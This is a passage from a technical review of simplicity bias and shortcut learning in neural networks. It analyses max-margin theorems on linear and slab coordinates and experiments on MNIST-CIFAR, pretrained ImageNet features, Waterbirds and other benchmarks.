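Morwani and colleagues applied this result to the IFM. In addition to the earlier conditions on the coordinates, they require that the linear coordinate can equal −γ and +γ, where γ is its smallest distance from zero, and that all coordinates have a bounded range and a bounded density. The proof doesn't use the condition that at least one nonlinear coordinate separates the classes completely. That condition only ensures that the network is ignoring something useful.

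Theorem 4.1 states that if γ is at least 1, the network with the largest normalised margin is unique and has two kinds of neuron in equal shares. Written out, with S = 1, it is

f(x) = [ReLU(1 + γx₁) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²)).

Both kinds depend only on x₁. On the data, one is active only for positive examples and the other only for negative ones. The normalised margin is √(1 + γ²)/4, or 0.354 at γ = 1. The network meets the definition of LD-SB with a single direction and no error in either condition, however many slabs there are.

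The theorem depends on which values are possible, not how common they are, because the margin is a minimum over all possible examples. A rare value close to the threshold therefore affects the result as much as a common one.

### Why no other neuron does better

The proof needs an upper bound on the normalised margin of every possible network. Any weighting of the examples gives one. The smallest value of y·f(x) cannot exceed its weighted average, and the weighted average is a sum of contributions from single neurons. So no network's normalised margin can exceed the largest contribution, per unit of S, that one neuron can make to the weighted average.

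Morwani and colleagues choose a weighting that makes this bound as low as possible. Half of the weight is on one negative example, (−γ, 0, …, 0). The other half is spread equally over the 2^(d−1) positive examples (γ, ±1, …, ±1), one for each combination of signs. (The paper's displayed formula swaps the two masses, but its calculations give each class half of the weight.)

We can scale a neuron with a positive output weight so that (w, b) has length 1. On a positive example its input is α + X, where α = γw₁ + b comes from the linear coordinate and the constant, and X is the weighted sum of the slab values. X averages zero and X² averages s² over all combinations of signs, where s is the length of the vector of slab weights. The question is whether nonzero slab weights give the neuron any advantage.

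The paper answers it with a bound on the tail of X, but there is a shorter argument. Since ReLU(u) = (u + |u|)/2, and the average of |u| is never more than the square root of the average of u²,

average of ReLU(α + X) ≤ ½ · [α + √(α² + s²)].

The total length is fixed, so slab weights leave less for w₁ and b, and α is at most √(1 + γ²) · √(1 − s²). Both terms in the bracket are therefore at most √(1 + γ²), and the first reaches that bound only if s = 0, so the best neuron has no slab weights.

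For γ = 1, the average activation on positive examples is 1.41 if the neuron uses only the linear coordinate and the constant. The average falls to 1.00 if half of the squared length goes to one slab, and to 0.50 if all of the squared length does. A slab neuron has a lower average because it is active on only half of the positive examples, while a linear neuron is active on all of them.

When γ ≥ 1, the best neuron for the positive examples is inactive on the negative one, because its input there is proportional to 1 − γ². For neurons with negative output weights, slab weights only use up length, because every slab coordinate of the negative example is zero. The equal shares then follow because the smaller of the two classes' outputs determines the margin.

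The preference for the linear coordinate does not depend on unlimited data. With 49 slabs, the weighting in the proof covers about 560 trillion positive examples, far more than any training set contains. But the shorter argument requires only that the positive examples' slab values average zero and that their mean square along any direction be at most 1 + γ². For data that take only the values ±γ on the linear coordinate and 0 and ±1 on the slabs, we calculate that about 1,000 positive examples and their mirror images would normally be enough for 49 slabs at γ = 1.

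### Two kinds of margin

This result concerns the normalised margin, which measures the size of the output for a given size of the weights. Shah and colleagues use "margin" for the smallest distance in input space from any example to the decision boundary, and they point out that a network could make this distance larger by using all the features. A network can have a large value of one margin and a small value of the other, so the result doesn't contradict their point.

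We can compare the two for one linear coordinate with values ±1 and 49 3-slabs with values −1, 0 and +1. The function 2|x| − 1 classifies a single slab correctly, with outputs of −1 and +1. As a network it is

2 · ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1),

where the last unit reads no coordinate. Here S = 2 · (2 + 2 + 1) = 10, so the normalised margin is 0.1.

| Classifier | Distance to the boundary | Normalised margin |
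|---|---|---|
| Linear coordinate | 1 | 0.354 |
| 2\|x\| − 1 on one slab | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average of 2\|x\| − 1 over 49 slabs | 3.5 | 0.1 |

Averaging the slab functions raises the distance to half the square root of the number of slabs, consistent with the growth that Shah and colleagues noted. But each slab function outputs +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one, so their average does too. S also stays at 10, because each function gets 1/49 of its original weight.

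No network that reads only these slabs has a normalised margin above 0.1, however many slabs there are and however it combines them. We show this by the same method as in the proof, this time putting 60% of the weight on the negative example.

If k linear coordinates each equal the label, one neuron can add them before applying ReLU, and their contributions all have the same sign. With weights of 1/√k, the sum has size √k, so the normalised margin rises to √(1 + k)/4. For k = 49 it is 1.77, five times the margin for one linear coordinate. A neuron can't combine slabs this way because their signs vary independently among positive examples. Maximising the normalised margin therefore favours using every linear coordinate, so the dependence on one coordinate in Theorem 4.1 requires that only one is linear.

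### When the linear coordinate is small

Theorem 4.1 does not cover γ below 1, but we can work out what happens for 3-slabs with values 0 and ±1. The best network that uses only the linear coordinate then has a normalised margin of

γ / (2√(1 + γ²)).

This falls below 0.1, the best value for slabs alone, when γ is less than about 0.20. But a network does not have to choose between the two kinds of coordinate. At γ = 0.25, consider

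0.4 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.25) + 0.4 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.25) − 2 · ReLU(0.25 − x₁),

where x₂ is a slab. Its output is +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one, and S = 7.72, so its normalised margin is 0.129. The best linear-only network reaches only 0.121.

We calculate that with one slab, the linear-only network has the largest margin down to γ = 1/√11, or about 0.30. Below that, a network that also uses the slab has a larger margin. This holds for any number of slabs, since adding slabs cannot lower the best margin. If a network still relies only on the linear coordinate below this threshold, the explanation must lie in how training proceeds, because the network does not have the largest margin.

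Early training plausibly explains this dependence when there are many noise coordinates. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, reducing γ from 1 to 0.25 would lower the linear pull from 0.50 to 0.125, still about six times the slab's pull of 0.02. But with only one linear and one slab coordinate, the growth rates in the previous section are higher for the slab once γ is below 0.58. On such data, neither explanation predicts that the network will rely only on a very small linear coordinate.

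Using the slab at γ = 0.25 also gives only a slight advantage. When S = 50, the smallest outputs are 6.1 for the linear-only network and 6.5 for the mixed one, so their losses differ only by a factor of about 1.5. Even if training eventually reaches the largest margin, a network could spend a long time close to the linear-only solution. An experimenter could look for this by training on noisy high-dimensional data with γ = 0.25 and measuring reliance on the slab throughout a very long run.

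These thresholds do not apply to LMS-5, whose linear coordinate has a gap parameter γ of only 0.1 but whose 5-slabs are also harder to separate. A function of one 5-slab must rise and fall steeply across four gaps of width 0.2. We calculate that this limits its normalised margin to 1/120, or 0.008, and that a sum of such functions over many slabs has the same limit. The linear coordinate alone gives a margin of 0.050, so a small γ does not by itself rule out a margin explanation for the results on LMS-5. Neurons that mix several coordinates might do better than either, so we have not proved that the linear-only network has the largest margin.

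### Scale and the lazy regime

Linearity matters in Theorem 4.1. When γ = 1, the linear coordinate and the slabs have values of the same size, but the linear coordinate's margin is 3.5 times as large. A large enough slab can overcome this advantage. If we keep γ = 1 and give one slab the values 0 and ±c, the linear-only network has the largest margin only up to c = √6, or about 2.4.

This threshold also depends on the overall scale of the data, because the constants inside the hidden units do not grow with the inputs. For larger γ, the threshold is c = √(3(1 + γ²)), so c/γ approaches √3 as γ grows. At this ratio, slab neurons also start to grow faster than linear ones in early training. The two explanations therefore make nearly the same prediction when the inputs are large.

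In the lazy regime, scale matters more. The network acts as a fixed kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs. This kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, and it cannot adapt to favour one axis. Training finds the classifier with the largest margin for this kernel, which may differ from the one found in the rich regime.

Theorem 4.2 of Morwani and colleagues gives the earlier result that a lazy network followed the linear coordinate in every conflict at values that occur in the data. It covers only data with the values ±γ on the linear coordinate and 0 and ±1 on the others, a much narrower class than Theorem 4.1 covers. It also requires d to be large and γ to be at least 7 but less than a small multiple of √d. Changing the linear coordinate by an amount of order γ reverses the network's prediction, while a classifier that used the slabs could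 keep its prediction under changes of order √d.

The condition γ ≥ 7 makes the linear coordinate at least seven times as large as any slab, so the theorem does not show how the network behaves when they have equal scale. The formulas in its proof imply that, as the number of slabs grows, an input with slab values from a positive example gets a positive prediction as long as x₁ is above −0.68γ − 1.68/γ. The table applies this threshold to the conflict in which x₁ = −γ.

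| γ | x₁ in the conflict | Prediction switches at | Network follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2.4 | the slabs |
| 2 | −2 | −2.2 | the slabs |
| 3 | −3 | −2.6 | the linear coordinate |
| 7 | −7 | −5.0 | the linear coordinate |

The switch from the slabs to the linear coordinate occurs at γ = 2.3. The theorem's value of 7 is therefore higher than necessary, but some such condition is needed. At equal scale, the lazy network follows the slabs in this conflict, while the network with the largest margin in the rich regime does not use them.

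The lazy regime may also be only a stage of training. Chizat and Bach trained a network of 1,000 units from very large initial weights. The network first approached the largest-margin classifier for the fixed kernel and, after much longer training, the one for the rich regime. An experimenter could therefore find different patterns of reliance in the same run, depending on when they stop training.

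### A large margin from an unreliable shortcut

Maximising the margin can also favour a less reliable coordinate over a more reliable one, even when both are linear. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this for linear classifiers on a simple IFM dataset. The first coordinate is a shortcut with values ±B, whose sign matches the label with probability ρ. The second equals the label, and the other d − 2 are Gaussian noise.

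A linear model was trained on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9, then tested on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It classified every training example correctly, with a training loss of around 10⁻⁹, so a failure to fit the data does not explain its test accuracy of less than 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the others.

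For a linear model, the weight vector with the largest margin is the shortest one that gives y·(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training example. A model that uses only the second coordinate needs a weight of 1, so the squared length of its weight vector is 1. Suppose the shortcut has the wrong sign in just one of the 1,000 examples. A weight of 0.16 on the shortcut adds 1.6 to y·(w·x) in the other 999 examples and subtracts 1.6 in the exception. The model can correct the exception with the noise coordinates, whose values in that example form a vector of length about 17. A weight vector of length 0.15 in the same direction adds about 2.6, which brings y·(w·x) for the exception to about 1.

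The total squared length is then about 0.05, one twentieth of that for the reliable coordinate. The noise weights hardly affect the other 999 examples, because those examples' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to the weights. The model with the largest margin therefore relies mostly on the shortcut and memorises the exception.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let k be the number of training examples, out of n, in which the shortcut has the wrong sign. Suppose k is less than n/10, d is at least C₁·k·log(3n), and B exceeds C₂·√(d/k), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Then, for large enough n, the shortcut contributes more to the output than the reliable coordinate does, with high probability, and the model does no better than chance on new examples in which the shortcut is wrong. This can happen even when there are fewer coordinates than training examples.

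The theorem may not explain their experiment, though. With about 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, k·log(3n) is about 800, while d is 300, so the theorem applies only if C₁ is below about 0.37. The model may instead have been far from the largest margin, and still relied on the shortcut because its larger scale made it faster to learn early in training.

With unlimited data the result reverses, and the largest margin requires zero weight on the shortcut. Exceptions then occur with every combination of noise values, so no noise weights can correct them all. In Theorem 4.1, by contrast, the preference for the linear coordinate remains however much data there is.

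The same distinction helps explain the noisy LMS-7 results. No function of the noisy linear coordinate can classify every example, so with unlimited data the network with the largest margin would have to use the slabs. With a finite training set, a network can instead use the linear coordinate and memorise the exceptions, as the linear model does here. The memorisation in Shah and colleagues' networks fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that memorising gives them a larger margin than using the slabs would.

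As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that encourage y·f(x) to be the same on all examples. These losses fall as y·f(x) rises to a threshold, then increase again. In their linear dataset, if there are more examples than coordinates, only the reliable coordinate can give every example the same y·f(x), so the losses penalise reliance on a shortcut that is sometimes wrong. Like spectral decoupling, however, they would not make a network use the slabs when the linear coordinate equals the label.

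### From the theorem to real networks

The argument for exclusive reliance has two parts. Morwani and colleagues prove that a particular network has the largest normalised margin, whatever the training procedure. The claim that training reaches this network depends on a result by Chizat and Bach, which assumes that training converges. Chizat and Bach leave open whether it always does, and they give no general estimate of how long it would take, even for infinitely wide networks. They do prove a rate of about log(t)/√t after t steps for simplified versions in which each neuron's direction stays fixed, but in those versions the neurons cannot turn towards the linear axis.

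A network of finite width may also fail to reach the best margin. Chizat and Bach cite a result by Lyu and Li (2019) that the weights approach a point where small changes no longer improve the margin to first order, though a larger change might. This is less likely to matter when the network has many neurons in varied directions, and Chizat and Bach found that their theory described networks of 1,000 units well. But their test data were not slabs, and they did not measure reliance on individual coordinates.

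The proof is harder to extend to deeper networks. It considers neurons one at a time, which works because a network with one hidden layer is a sum of neurons that each read the input directly. In a deeper network, later units read the outputs of earlier ones, so several units can share the computation of a slab's shape. The values 0.354 and 0.1 therefore do not carry over. Shah and colleagues also found exclusive reliance in convolutional and recurrent networks, but the evidence there is experimental. Morwani and colleagues leave deeper networks and finite width to future work.

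## Carrying the test over to images and pretrained features

Ordinary photographs don't come with a list of coordinates, so an experimenter can instead build images from separate blocks and treat each block as one coordinate. Shah and colleagues did this with MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset that combines handwritten digits from MNIST with small photographs from CIFAR. Images in one class show the digit 0 above an automobile, and images in the other show the digit 1 above a truck. These images fit the IFM if the experimenter pairs digits and photographs at random within each class.

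### Reliance on the digit

Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images. All four reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photographs left the logits almost unchanged, while replacing the digits shuffled them across the two classes. Shah and colleagues also repeated their search for a single change that reverses a network's predictions, and 99.3% of this change fell on the digit. Yet the networks could have learned the photographs, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

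The digit corresponds to the linear coordinate in LMS-k and the photograph to the slabs, although nobody can count the straight pieces in the best boundary between automobiles and trucks. The digit is also more reliable. If a network misclassifies 0.1% of digits and 4.6% of photographs, the naive Bayes weights are 6.9 for the digit and 3.0 for the photograph. The optimal classifier would therefore also follow the digit when the two conflict, but its logit would fall from 9.9 when they agree to 3.9 when they conflict. The networks' logits barely changed, and this, rather than their predictions following the digit, is the evidence that they neglected the photograph.

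### Training with Adam

Vasudeva and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, another convolutional network, on a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the photograph always determined the label but the digit matched the label in only 95% or 99% of training images. They tested the network on equal numbers of all four combinations of digit and photograph, and reported its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination where it did worst. They measured this on the original test images and on images with a black top half, and again after retraining only the last layer on data in which the digit did not predict the label.

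| Digit matches label | Optimiser | Original images | Black top half | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| 95% | Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |
| 99% | SGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| 99% | Adam | 0.2% | 0.4% | 71.4% |

Adam, which takes larger steps than SGD along weights with weak gradients, did better in every column. But with the digit at 95%, the Adam network still followed the digit in about 86% of images in its worst group. The last column shows that both networks' hidden layers contained information about the photograph that their outputs hardly used.

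To estimate how much the photograph should have counted, we assume that a network can classify photographs with 95.4% accuracy, as GoogLeNet did, and that their evidence is Gaussian. The photograph then contributes an average of 5.7 in favour of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 3.4, compared with 2.94 for a digit with 95% predictivity and 4.60 for one with 99%. We calculate that naive Bayes would follow the photograph in 79% of conflicts with the 95% digit and 63% of conflicts with the 99% digit. Training with Adam made the network neglect the photograph less, but the network remained far from optimal.

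These results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues, whose digits always matched the label. Adam's advantage on the original images almost disappeared when the digit's predictivity rose from 95% to 99%, so Adam might not help at 100%.

Vasudeva and colleagues did find an advantage for Adam with a fully predictive simple feature in a smaller experiment. They added a coloured patch of 2 by 2 pixels to images of digits, red for the digit 0 and green for the digits 1 and 2, and trained a network with one hidden layer to separate the two groups. In the test images they swapped the colours, so the patch and the digit indicated different groups in every image. The network trained with Adam followed the digit in 86% of them, and the one trained with SGD in 66.6%, so even the SGD network did not rely only on the patch. The patch was so small that it may have been less available than the whole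 digit in MNIST-CIFAR.

### Blocking the directions that a network has used

Another approach keeps the data and the optimiser but stops the network from reusing what it has already learned. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer fully connected network in repeated rounds on MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit fully predicted the label. After each round, he used the singular value decomposition of every weight matrix to find its three strongest input directions. He then restarted training from new random weights, with all the directions collected so far removed from both the weights and their updates. This method blocks directions in every layer, whereas OrthoP removes them only from the input.

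In the first round, replacing each digit with one from the other class gave an error of nearly 100%, and replacing the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, replacing the photographs gave errors above 70%, so the networks were now classifying most conflicting images by the photograph. In the first layer, the two strongest directions detected digits at first, and later rounds used finer and finer details of the digit. The network relied on the photograph only when little usable information about the digit remained.

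The networks in this series therefore switched from using the digit to using the photograph, rather than combining the two as naive Bayes would. They also became less accurate on ordinary validation images, although training error stayed near zero. To get one classifier that uses both halves, an experimenter would have to combine networks from different rounds.

Two comparisons show that not every change to the updates has this effect. When Yunis flattened each weight matrix into one long vector and made the updates perpendicular to the earlier vectors, the networks did not learn the photograph. Perpendicularity is a weak requirement in a space with so many dimensions. Networks trained with Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker directions relatively large updates, did not use the photograph either. This is another reason to doubt that changing the optimiser is enough when the simple feature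 determines the label.

Yunis also trained a linear classifier on the middle layers of five early networks and five late ones. It distinguished automobiles from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for the early networks and 69.3% for the late ones. The reported spread for the late networks is 3.9 points, almost as large as the 4.2-point difference, so the replacement tests are stronger evidence.

The method did not clearly help larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles on small versions of ImageNet photographs and used their features to classify a different set of images. Ensembles with blocked directions reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for ordinary ensembles. He suggests that the networks may have learned the same features in a rearranged form, because perpendicular weights can still carry the same information. A different method, which penalised similarity between the networks' internal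 representations, raised accuracy to 35.7%, but a version of it for language models did no better than ordinary ensembles.

### Pretrained features

Morwani and colleagues applied their projection test to features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept this network fixed and trained a new network with one hidden layer on its 2,048 outputs. Each coordinate of the new network's input is therefore a learned feature rather than a pixel value.

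They used ImageNet, ten of its easier classes (Imagenette), two of those ten (b-Imagenette), MNIST-CIFAR, and Waterbirds, which shows waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. The table gives their results in the rich regime. "Predictions changed" is the share of mixed inputs that the network labels differently from the image that supplied the part inside the subspace.

| Dataset | Classes | Rank of P | Predictions changed | Accuracy of first network | Accuracy after removing the subspace and retraining |
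|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-Imagenette | 2 | 1 | 6.4% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 10 | 12.0% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 3 | 6.8% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 2 | 1 | 5.4% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 150 | 13.1% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

On ImageNet, 150 of the 2,048 directions determined about 87% of the predictions, but a new network trained without them could do almost as well. On Imagenette, the gap after retraining was much larger, at almost 8 points.

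The remaining directions still had some effect on the networks' outputs. Mixing in another image's values along those directions changed the logits by 16% to 39% of their size, depending on the dataset. On b-Imagenette, only about half of the mixed inputs combine images with different labels, so the 6.4% could mean that the remaining directions decided the prediction for about 13% of those inputs.

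In the lazy regime, the results were similar for most datasets, although the subspaces were often larger. The exception was Waterbirds, where 20.7% of predictions still changed with a subspace of six directions. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the effective rank of the weights also fell during training, but less in the early layers.

Low rank is weaker evidence here than in the IFM, because any linear classifier for c classes bases its predictions on at most c − 1 directions. A linear classifier could use all 2,048 features and still need only one direction for b-Imagenette and nine for Imagenette, about as many as the networks used. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence, since 150 directions is far below the maximum of 999. For the small datasets, the evidence for neglected features is mostly the accuracy after retraining, and the optimal classifier in the earlier counterexample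 with 200 Gaussian coordinates would pass that test too.

The pretrained features may well resemble the counterexample. ResNet-50 learned them with a linear last layer, which encourages many features that relate linearly to the label. Morwani and colleagues also measured how well a straight line reproduced each network's decisions in the plane of its two strongest directions. On b-Imagenette, the line reproduced 96.1% of the first network's decisions and 95.3% of the second's. On Waterbirds, the figures were 97.3% and 93.2%. The second network was less linear, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. If the data met the conditions of Theorem 4.1, no other linear coordinate would remain after the removal, and the second network would need a clearly nonlinear boundary.

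### Ensembles and robustness to noise

If the second network uses different features from the first, combining them should give a more robust classifier. Morwani and colleagues tested this by taking a weighted average of the two OrthoP networks' logits and adding Gaussian noise to the pretrained features. The OrthoP ensembles kept much more of their accuracy than ensembles whose second network was retrained on the same features. They were about as robust as ensembles from Evading-SB, a method by Teney and colleagues (2022) that trains networks to respond to different changes in the input.

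The experiment tests only noise in the 2,048 features, which is different from noise in the pixels. Testing with either kind of noise doesn't show what happens when a background stops predicting the label.

Greater robustness to noise also does not prove that the first network neglected any features. In the 200-coordinate counterexample, the optimal classifier gives the coordinates with variance 4 a quarter of the weight of the others. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every coordinate, the variances become 29 and 26, so the best weights are almost equal. We calculate that the original classifier's accuracy falls to 88.2%. The classifier trained on the remaining directions gives much more weight to the coordinates with variance 4. Adding its calibrated logit raises accuracy to 90.1%, and the best weighted combination reaches 91.1%. The ensemble helps because the noise has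 changed the best weights, even though the first classifier used every coordinate.

Morwani and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs and mistakes. The table gives the correlation between the logits of the first and second networks within each class, and the share of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other does not make.

| Dataset | Correlation, ordinary retraining | Correlation, OrthoP | Correlation, Evading-SB | Unshared mistakes, OrthoP | Unshared mistakes, Evading-SB |
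|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-Imagenette | 99.9% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 21.2% | 17.9% |
| Imagenette | 99.3% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Waterbirds | 99.7% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 14.5% | 13.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 99.8% | 78.7% | 76.2% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 99.5% | 92.5% | 98.8% | 12.3% | 5.0% |

On most datasets, both methods made the second network differ more from the first than ordinary retraining did. OrthoP clearly outperformed Evading-SB on ImageNet, and the two were close elsewhere.

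### Testing the independence assumption

On IFM data that meet the conditions of Theorem 4.1, the outputs of the two OrthoP networks are independent given the label, so their correlation within each class should be zero. Suppose also that the logits are calibrated, meaning that confidence matches accuracy, and that the classes are equally common. Each logit is then a sum of log-likelihood ratios from separate coordinates, and adding the two logits gives the naive Bayes rule.

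The measured correlations of 79% to 94% are far from zero. If the logits on b-Imagenette are Gaussian within each class, combining two independent networks with accuracies of 93.4% and 91.4% would give an accuracy of 97.9%. With a correlation of 0.91, adding their calibrated logits would give only 92.9%, slightly less than the first network alone, and the sum would be almost twice as large as it should be. Naive Bayes double counts in the same way when it treats a copied feature as new evidence. We calculate that the best weight for the second network on ordinary data would be almost exactly zero.

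The correlations should be interpreted with some caution because the definition does not specify how to treat networks with several output logits. If it pools the logits for all classes, two networks could be correlated even if they are independent given the label, because both give the correct class a high logit.

Counting shared mistakes avoids this problem. If the networks made mistakes independently, the less accurate one would repeat the other's mistakes at its overall error rate, about 9% on b-Imagenette and 30% on ImageNet, or somewhat more if some classes are harder than others. It actually repeated 79% and 88% of them. For b-Imagenette, Gaussian logits with a correlation of 0.91 predict about 77%, so the two measurements agree.

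One possible explanation is that the features themselves are dependent. If a fish is small, blurred or partly hidden, every feature, including its shape and texture, probably gives weaker evidence. Two networks could then use separate features and still have correlated logits, and no projection would make the logits independent.

Another explanation is that OrthoP removes the first feature incompletely. On b-Imagenette it removes one direction out of 2,048. If the same visual property affects many of the pretrained features, the second network can recover it from the remaining directions.

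MNIST-CIFAR helps separate these explanations because random pairing makes the digit and the photograph independent given the label. If the first network used only the digit and the second only the photograph, the second would repeat about 1% of the first's mistakes. It repeated about 94%, though this figure is based on very few mistakes. The second network was also 99.0% accurate, more than GoogLeNet achieved from the photographs alone, so it probably still used the digit. Incomplete removal is therefore the more likely explanation on this dataset. The early rounds of Yunis's experiment also support it, since the networks moved on to finer details of the digit before they used the photograph.

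For ordinary photographs, the correlation could come from incomplete removal of the first feature, dependence between the features, or both. Removing more directions and retraining would help distinguish these explanations. If the correlation fell steadily while accuracy stayed high, incomplete removal would be the better explanation. If the correlation stayed high, that would suggest dependence but not prove it, because some of the first feature might still remain.

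A different way of training the second network avoids double counting. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a first network learns the simple feature. A second network then trains with the first one's log-probabilities added to its own logits. Training fits this sum to the label, so the second network learns only the evidence that the first one lacks. On IFM data, if the first network has learned exactly the evidence of one coordinate, the ideal second network gives the sum of all the other log-likelihood ratios. If the features are dependent, the second network learns a correction instead. But when the first feature determines the label, as the digit does in the original MNIST-CIFAR, the first network can be confident about every example, which leaves the second almost nothing to learn from.

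### Benchmarks with minority groups

Many datasets for studying shortcuts contain a feature that predicts the label for most training examples but not all. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Waterbirds over land and landbirds over water form the minority groups. In minority-group images, the shortcut (the background) already conflicts with the core feature (the bird), so the experimenter doesn't have to overwrite anything. Worst-group accuracy measures how well a network handles the hardest of these conflicts.

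The general IFM formula allows such imperfect shortcuts, but Theorem 4.1 does not cover them because it requires a coordinate that completely separates the classes. The independence assumption suits some benchmarks better than others. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so bird and background can be nearly independent given the label. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the label is whether the person has blonde hair, and the shortcut is gender. Hair length probably depends on gender even among blonde people, so the features are unlikely to be independent given the label.

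The benchmarks also score groups that are rare in training, so low worst-group accuracy can result from optimal use of the training distribution, without any preference for simple features. Suppose a network can read the core feature with 90% accuracy, and the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time in training. If both features are binary and independent given the label, their naive Bayes weights are 2.20 and 2.94, so the optimal rule always follows the shortcut. This rule is right in 95% of cases overall but never in the minority groups. On a test set with groups of equal size, the shortcut has no predictive value, and a rule that uses only the core feature is right 90% of the time in every group.

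For their Waterbirds results, Morwani and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so the minority groups counted for little. The accuracies of 90.3% and 89.9% show that the second network could still predict the label, but not whether it used the bird or the background.

Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to decide how one sentence relates to another, and negation words are the shortcut for contradiction. In CivilComments, the classifier must recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. They started from pretrained networks and chose the models with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Adam gave clearly better worst-group accuracy and slightly better average accuracy. But on the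 image datasets, they took the SGD settings from earlier work and tried four combinations of settings for Adam, so some of Adam's advantage may come from tuning.

The dataset de-biasing paper examines how a shortcut's strength and the imbalance between groups combine. Its condition for simplicity bias, β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, again compares the strengths of the two features, where α is the share of majority examples. The paper proves, for a simplified model in the lazy regime, that when this condition holds, the expected loss on minority examples rises above log 2 early in training, while the loss on majority examples falls below it. A loss of log 2 is what a model gets by assigning each label a probability of 50%.

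When the groups are equal in size, α is 0.5 and the left side of the condition is zero, however strong the shortcut is. The paper's experiments allow a rough check of this prediction because they compare a random 10% of the training data with a 10% chosen using known group labels to balance the groups. Balancing changes the relative sizes of the groups but not the features.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, random 10% | Worst-group accuracy, balanced 10% | Worst-group accuracy, all training data |
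|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.2% | 92.7% | 81.2% |
| Coloured MNIST | 1.8% | 71.7% | 56.6% |
| MetaShift | 66.0% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| UrbanCars-B | 51.1% | 84.0% | 66.0% |

Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points or more on three of the datasets, and these networks also did better than networks trained on all the data. Imbalance therefore accounts for much of the reliance on shortcuts there. Part of the gain may come from having more minority examples, which also give the network more chances to learn the core feature. On MetaShift, balancing raised worst-group accuracy by only about 4 points, so most of the worst-group errors there must have another cause, such as a core feature that is hard to learn from so few photographs.
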